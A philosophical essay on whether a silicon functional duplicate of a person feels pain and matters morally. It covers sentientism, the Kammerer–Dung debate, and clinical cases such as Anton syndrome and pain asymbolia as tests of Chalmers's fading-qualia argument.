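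The same answer counts against what Papineau says about men and women. If neuroscientists found that the two sexes had different pain circuits, few women would wonder whether their brothers felt pain. Most would conclude that the difference didn't matter, and they would be right if men's pains had been among the examples all along. This shows that "pain" can't name any property narrower than what human beings have in common. But "some arrangement of neurons that realises S" includes all humans and still excludes silicon. Thompson and Papineau therefore have to draw a limit to meet the objection, but they can defend that limit, and the objection doesn't settle whether the double feels pain.

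### Is it wrong to hurt the double?

Sentientism implies that torturing the double is bad if it feels bad to the double. Thompson argues that if there is no fact about how the torture feels to the double, there is no fact about whether the torture is bad. He concludes that at least one of three things must be true: sentientism is false, illusionism is false, or pain can't be defined by ostension.

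Someone who gives up sentientism can still object to the torture. *Consciousness ain't all that* argues for taking seriously the view that moral standing depends on functional properties and may not require consciousness. On that view, the double should matter as much as Anna does, because it shares her organisation. But the hurting itself may then contribute little to what makes the torture wrong, though most people think it contributes nearly everything.

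Giving up illusionism isn't enough to escape the problem. Papineau isn't an illusionist, since he thinks pain is real and material, but he still finds no fact about whether the double is in pain. A view such as dualism would help, because on that view "pain" names a special property that fits our intuitive idea of it. Birch says the indeterminacy doesn't arise in any straightforward way for dualists, although they have to explain how anyone could know which creatures have the special property. Thompson's second option should therefore be that materialism, or at least Papineau's version of it, is false.

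Brown and Papineau think that illusionists and materialists of Papineau's kind disagree only about a word. When astronomers found that there were no celestial spheres, they could have said either that stars weren't fixed to spheres or that there were no stars, and they would have been describing the same sky. If "conscious" works the same way, choosing between these two views can't change anything about the double. *Defending Sentientism* also points out that illusionism doesn't by itself imply that nobody suffers.

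Another of Thompson's readers chooses the third option and compares morality to old laws that courts have to apply to new technology. The US Constitution protects "papers" from unreasonable searches, and a lawyer at the Supreme Court recently described Google's location records as "virtual private papers". Our moral intuitions likewise developed before digital brains existed, so we have to ask whether such a brain is more like a human brain or other digital things. The reader finds the functional answer the most reasonable, but doesn't think it is objectively correct. If someone hasn't decided what she means by "pain", "no amount of pointing will help".

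Under this approach, sentientists can reach a verdict about the double only by choosing what to count as pain. Someone who chose to count only states of neurons would not be mistaken about the double, and could torture it with a clear conscience.

Birch considers whether we could do better with a rule for indeterminate cases. He has animals such as birds and octopuses in mind, but his rules also apply to the double. Suppose that Anna and the double both have burns, and a doctor has one dose of aspirin. One rule lets her treat the double as conscious or as unconscious, as long as she sticks to her choice in later cases. A great deal would then depend on an arbitrary first choice. Another rule tells her to treat the double exactly as she would treat a conscious person, which ignores the fact that only Anna is definitely in pain. She could instead always give Anna priority, or give the double's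 burn less weight. If she halves its severity, the double gets the aspirin only when its burn is more than twice as bad as Anna's, but nothing determines that ½ is the right weight.

Birch has a deeper worry about any rule that favours the definite cases. He imagines a bird that evolves human-level powers of reflection and forms a concept of consciousness from its own experiences. By the same reasoning, the bird could give less weight to mammals because their brains work differently from its own. The double could likewise decide that Anna's burn should count for half.

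### The exchange between Kammerer and Dung

François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), uses this indeterminacy to argue against sentientism. If materialism is true, he argues, for many animals and machines there is no fact about whether they are sentient. But moral standing can't be indeterminate on that scale, he says, because our moral decisions would become arbitrary. He concludes that sentience can't be what separates the creatures that matter most from the rest.

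Leonard Dung (2024), in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies that this follows only from one kind of materialism. Papineau thinks our concept of an experience includes no description of causes and effects. Materialists such as Lewis and Dennett think such descriptions are part of how we understand consciousness. We believe, for example, that a creature that reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, and that a mere lookup table isn't conscious. Dung suggests beliefs like these could fix what "consciousness" refers to, much as "a transparent, odourless liquid that freezes at 0°C" helps to fix what "water" refers to. This is a version of Thompson's third option, on which we don't rely on pointing alone.

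Kammerer (2024) replies in *Sentientism still under threat* that the beliefs people share don't settle the question. A neural property and a functional one can both fit the belief about lookup tables, and the intuitions that might decide between them conflict. Many people think they would stay conscious if silicon chips gradually replaced their neurons, which favours the functional property. Many also think the population of China wouldn't become a conscious mind if its members carried out a mind's functional organisation, which favours the neural one. A functionalist could try to explain away the second intuition, but then her explanation, rather than a shared belief, would settle the question.

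Dung also suggests that because people think of consciousness as definitely present or absent, the word probably refers to something that is either definitely present or definitely absent. Kammerer answers with a story about identical twins who are never seen together and both introduce themselves as "Bob". Someone who meets them on different days is sure that Bob is one man who is either in the room or not, but that certainty doesn't make "Bob" refer to one twin rather than the other.

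Dung is more persuasive about ordinary borderline cases. Someone might have a duty to give $10 a month to charity but no duty to give a million, and it is hard to believe that a single cent marks the boundary. Every plausible theory of moral standing has some borderline cases, so a few uncertain animals are no special problem for sentientism. The double is different because, on Papineau's view, the indeterminacy extends to every creature that has S without P.

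Dung's remaining argument is that three claims can't all be true: Papineau's kind of materialism, sentientism, and the claim that moral standing is mostly definite. Dung thinks the first is the easiest to give up. Birch calls it wishful thinking to reject a theory of mind because it leads to a bleak moral predicament, but that is too harsh a description of Dung's argument. If we have good reason to be confident in sentientism, a theory that conflicts with it is less likely to be true.

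Kammerer disputes that confidence. People are sure pain matters because its badness seems obvious when they attend to it, but materialists already hold that introspection misleads people by making experiences seem non-physical. Dung replies that introspection is still reliable about whether one is in pain, and that the judgment "this is bad" implies nothing about whether pain is physical. Kammerer compares people who trust introspection about value to someone who believes the Bible is infallible, for whom a single error would be devastating. The comparison works against anyone who claims to be certain, but it has much less force against someone who thinks introspection is usually right, and she can go on believing that pain is bad.

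Kammerer also complains that Dung defends too weak a claim, that conscious experience sometimes contributes to what matters. Sentientists usually claim that a conscious pain matters much more than a similar state that nobody feels. To decide how to treat the double, we need to know whether this stronger claim is true. Everyone agrees that the double has a state with the causes and effects of pain, and the moral question is how much worse it would be if that state also hurt.

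## Patients who are wrong about what they experience

Chalmers's case for the silicon double and Dung's defence of sentientism both rely on people being generally right about their own experiences. But neurologists have known for more than a century about patients who seem to be badly wrong about what they experience.

### Blind patients who say they can see

In Anton syndrome, a person is completely blind and doesn't know it. The syndrome is rare and usually results from damage to both occipital lobes, the regions at the back of the brain that process signals from the eyes. For *Insights into Anton Syndrome* (2024), Atallah, Badary and colleagues searched three databases and found 72 cases, in patients aged 6 to 96. Stroke was the most common cause, at about 40% of cases.

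Ferreira, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, describe a 61-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. A scan showed a new bleed, about 6.5 centimetres across, towards the back of the right side of his brain, and old damage towards the back of the left. He couldn't identify objects by sight, but he recognised them by touch. He didn't blink at sudden movements towards his eyes, but his pupils still reacted to light, which suggested that the fault was in his brain and not his eyes.

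His condition worsened, and surgeons operated. On the fifth day he could state his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He still didn't blink at threats or look towards the examiner, but he said he could see. When someone showed him a pair of scissors, he said he saw a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had named it correctly. Late in his stay, when he could recognise objects held close to his face, he acknowledged that his vision was poor.

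Ferreira and colleagues couldn't rule out delirium, and they had no formal tests of the patient's eyesight or reasoning to review, so his case is weak evidence about what a clear-headed person can get wrong.

*When visual metacognition fails*, by Michel, Gao and colleagues, reviews many other cases. In the oldest, Seneca describes a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind and kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms, saying hers were too dark. A modern patient couldn't say how many fingers his doctor was holding up. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and answered, "I can see well!!!"

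### Mistaking a mental image for sight

These patients are wrong about their eyesight, but some may be right about their experience. If a blind woman vividly imagines a room and mistakes the image for sight, she is wrong about where her experience comes from but right that she is having some kind of visual experience. Chalmers's linking principle is about experience, so it applies only to her judgment that she is having one.

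One blind patient may have mistaken mental images for sight. *Imagery without perception* (1995) describes a woman who went blind after strokes on both sides of her brain destroyed almost all of her primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. She denied being blind. She could still correctly answer questions about the shapes of letters and the colours of objects, which suggests that she could picture them. The researchers often traced what she claimed to see to something she had heard or touched and then pictured. Michel and colleagues recount that during one test she described a comb as a small exercise book. When asked whether the image might come from her memory, she replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

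*Facial blindsight* describes a 67-year-old man who couldn't detect a light anywhere in his visual field. When he heard someone nearby, he described a person in red clothes and a green hat. Chatterjee and Southwood (1995), in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, tested three people with this type of blindness and concluded that picturing things from memory doesn't require the primary visual cortex. So a person blinded by such damage can still form mental images, which she could mistake for sight.

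Imagery can't be the whole explanation. Some blind people have elaborate visual hallucinations, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome, and know that they are blind. So an Anton patient with vivid images must also have lost the ability to tell them from sight. Many other Anton patients deny their blindness but never describe an object that isn't there, and patients who recover don't report realising that they had only been imagining things.

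The patients who describe nothing pose the biggest problem for Chalmers, since they may have no visual experience and still believe that their sight is normal. But the main evidence that they have no imagery is that they don't report any, and we already have reason to doubt their reports.

### Losses that people overlook

Less dramatic mistakes are common. After a stroke, some people lose half of their visual field, a condition called hemianopia. Michel and colleagues report studies in which 19% to 88% of these patients were unaware of the loss. One study left out patients with psychiatric disorders, including dementia, and still found that 62% were unaware. In another study, 56% of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, didn't know they had blind areas, some about the size of a hand held at arm's length. People who are unaware of their hemianopia rarely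 report seeing objects that aren't there, and they often accept that something is wrong once a test shows it.

Michel and colleagues suggest that a person notices a visual loss when the signals she receives don't match the signals she expects. If nothing registers a mismatch, she goes on believing that her sight is normal. This can happen in three ways:

- Images generated by the brain fill the gap.
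- The damage also removes her ability to imagine normal sight, or a slow disease gradually changes what she expects.
- The system that updates her beliefs about her own mind doesn't work properly.

Oddly, the theory predicts that a partial loss is easier to notice than a total one. Several patients did become aware of their blindness only when some of their sight returned.

If this theory is right, it also explains how Joe, the person whose brain is half silicon, could fail to notice that his headache had faded, even if his reasoning were sound. His chips send the same signals his neurons would have sent, so nothing registers a mismatch. Schwitzgebel imagined a similar mechanism, but this one comes from an attempt to explain real patients.

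Joe's mistake would still be stranger than most of theirs. Someone who overlooks a blind area fails to notice that something is missing, whereas Joe would misdescribe an experience he is having. One man in the review had lost his colour vision and said every object he was shown was greyish. He blamed the lighting, so he was wrong about the cause but apparently right about how things looked to him. Joe would call the uniforms bright red even though they didn't look bright red to him.

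### Pain that no longer bothers the patient

Disorders and drugs that affect pain raise a different issue, because they can separate the two halves of "I am in pain, and it's awful!" Dennett discussed morphine patients who no longer minded their pain. Shriver mentions people who had cingulotomies, a type of brain surgery, for pain from terminal cancer.

Kupers, Adriaensen and colleagues (1991), in *Morphine differentially affects the sensory and affective pain ratings*, looked for this separation in 20 people with chronic pain. Each received morphine and a placebo at different times, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew which was which. The patients rated the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness separately on a 101-point scale. In the 14 patients whose pain came from nerve or brain damage, morphine lowered the unpleasantness ratings but not the sensation ratings. In the other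 six, whose pain had no known cause, morphine lowered neither rating.

Price (1985), in *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia*, used five-second bursts of heat at 45 to 51°C. Low doses of morphine reliably reduced only the unpleasantness, but the highest dose, 0.08 milligrams per kilogram, also reduced the intensity. Kupers and colleagues gave nearly four times as much and found no change in intensity, so whether morphine reduces unpleasantness alone seems to depend on the kind of pain as well as the dose. Their groups were small, though, so they could have missed a modest change. People who rate a pain as less unpleasant may still be bothered by it, so these experiments support a milder claim than the one in Dennett's anecdotes.

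The separation is more extreme in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise pain but don't react to it as others do. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since Schilder and Stengel described the first in 1928. Their patient barely responded when pricked, struck or pinched. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their observation that she "never attempts to avoid the investigator".

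Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, studied six patients, five with strokes and one with bleeding from an injury. All six could feel the stimuli and tell that they were painful, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions were absent or inadequate. Five also ignored verbal threats. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and unconcerned about this. All six had damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and that no study had replicated the finding.

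Patients in both groups would agree with "I am in pain" but not with "and it's awful", although some of those on morphine might only tone down the second statement. A third group would agree with neither. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved as if in pain during seizures but reported feeling none.

These people may all be right about what they feel. A man who says his pain doesn't bother him, and who does nothing to avoid it, is probably right. So these cases don't count against the linking principle the way Anton syndrome does.

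They do complicate the step from "same judgement" to "same pain", because a person can judge "I am in pain" without minding the pain. To show that the double suffers, a functionalist must show that it also shares Anna's judgement that the pain is awful. On a functional view of judgement, the double does share this judgement, since it is her duplicate. A machine less like Anna might judge that it is in pain without judging that the pain is awful.

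Asymbolia also challenges definitions of pain by its causal role, since these patients' pain has the usual causes but lacks many of the usual effects. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* describes a theory on which their pain keeps only its sensory component, which represents something like tissue damage, and is still recognisably pain. If so, their pain partly resembles Lewis's "mad pain". A functionalist can reply that pain is defined by its *typical* role in human beings, or that what these patients have is only part of pain.

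### Is anything wrong with Joe?

The linking principle covers only people whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired, and Chalmers uses this condition to exclude patients who deny their blindness. He writes that once the mechanisms that form a person's beliefs are impaired, "anything goes", and the person could just as easily believe he is Napoleon. Joe talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions and has no psychiatric disorder.

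This may be a good answer to the case of the man who took scissors for a white coat, but it is less convincing for some other patients. Michel and colleagues say that cognitive deficits contribute to some cases of Anton syndrome but may not be present in all of them. *The neurological implications of metacognition* discusses stroke patients who don't realise that one side of their body is weak, and concludes that damage to a limited area can remove awareness of the weakness while preserving other cognitive functions. But patients who are unaware that half of their visual field is missing tend to be overconfident when they solve riddles, compared with patients who are aware of it, so their reasoning may not be entirely normal either.

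Chalmers could reasonably say that all these patients are impaired in the one ability that counts, judging their own experiences. But Joe then has to meet the same standard. In *The border between seeing and thinking* (2023), Block denies that Joe does. According to Mogensen, Block argues that Joe naturally counts as having a "functional pathology", because the processes he uses for introspection are completely misfiring. Chalmers says that these processes work as well as anyone's, since Joe is a functional duplicate of a healthy person. Block objects that this defines pathology by functional organisation, which begs the question against people who think that material matters too.

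The disagreement is about what "unimpaired" means. Joe's introspection might count as unimpaired because its signals follow the normal pattern, or because it gives him true beliefs about his experiences. A fuel gauge can meet the first standard and fail the second. If a mechanic replaces the float in a car's fuel tank with a device that sends the signals a float would normally send, and the tank then leaks, the needle will still respond correctly to every signal but give the wrong fuel level. The thought experiment makes Joe unimpaired in the first sense, but a critic has no reason to accept that the normal pattern guarantees true beliefs in a brain that is half silicon. Joe is impaired in the second sense if his headache has faded, and Block is entitled to suppose that it has because Chalmers's argument starts from that supposition.

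Thompson made a similar complaint about admitting the chips but excluding the typewriter because of its organisation. Chalmers also relies on organisation to admit Joe and exclude the patients. The functionalist could answer the complaint about the typewriter, because we can deny that it judges anything without relying on a theory of pain. She can also show without circularity that Joe reasons better than a patient who confabulates, since anyone can listen to the two of them. But listening to Joe can't show that his *introspection* works, because he would say the same things if it didn't. So if she calls the patients' introspection pathological but not Joe's, she has to rely on her own theory of pain, which makes the argument circular.

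Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. He also thinks something bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

A functionalist might try to repair the argument with the clinical evidence. The patients who are wrong about their sight all have damage that changed how their eyes or brains work, and nothing comparable has happened to Joe. But a stroke destroys both neurons and the organisation they maintained, so we can't learn from these cases which loss explains the patients' errors.

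Doctors also discover such patients through their failures. In *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009) describe an 83-year-old woman who denied that she was blind but walked into objects. Joe wouldn't walk into anything. If people sometimes made mistakes like his, with no effect on what they said or did, no doctor would find out.

The patients still make Joe more plausible. They suggest that knowing one's own experience depends on particular processes of memory and comparison, and that people can be sincerely wrong about it when those processes fail. This weakens Chalmers's assumption that conscious, rational beings normally have such knowledge. But all these patients had damaged eyes or brains, and none was a functional duplicate of their former self.
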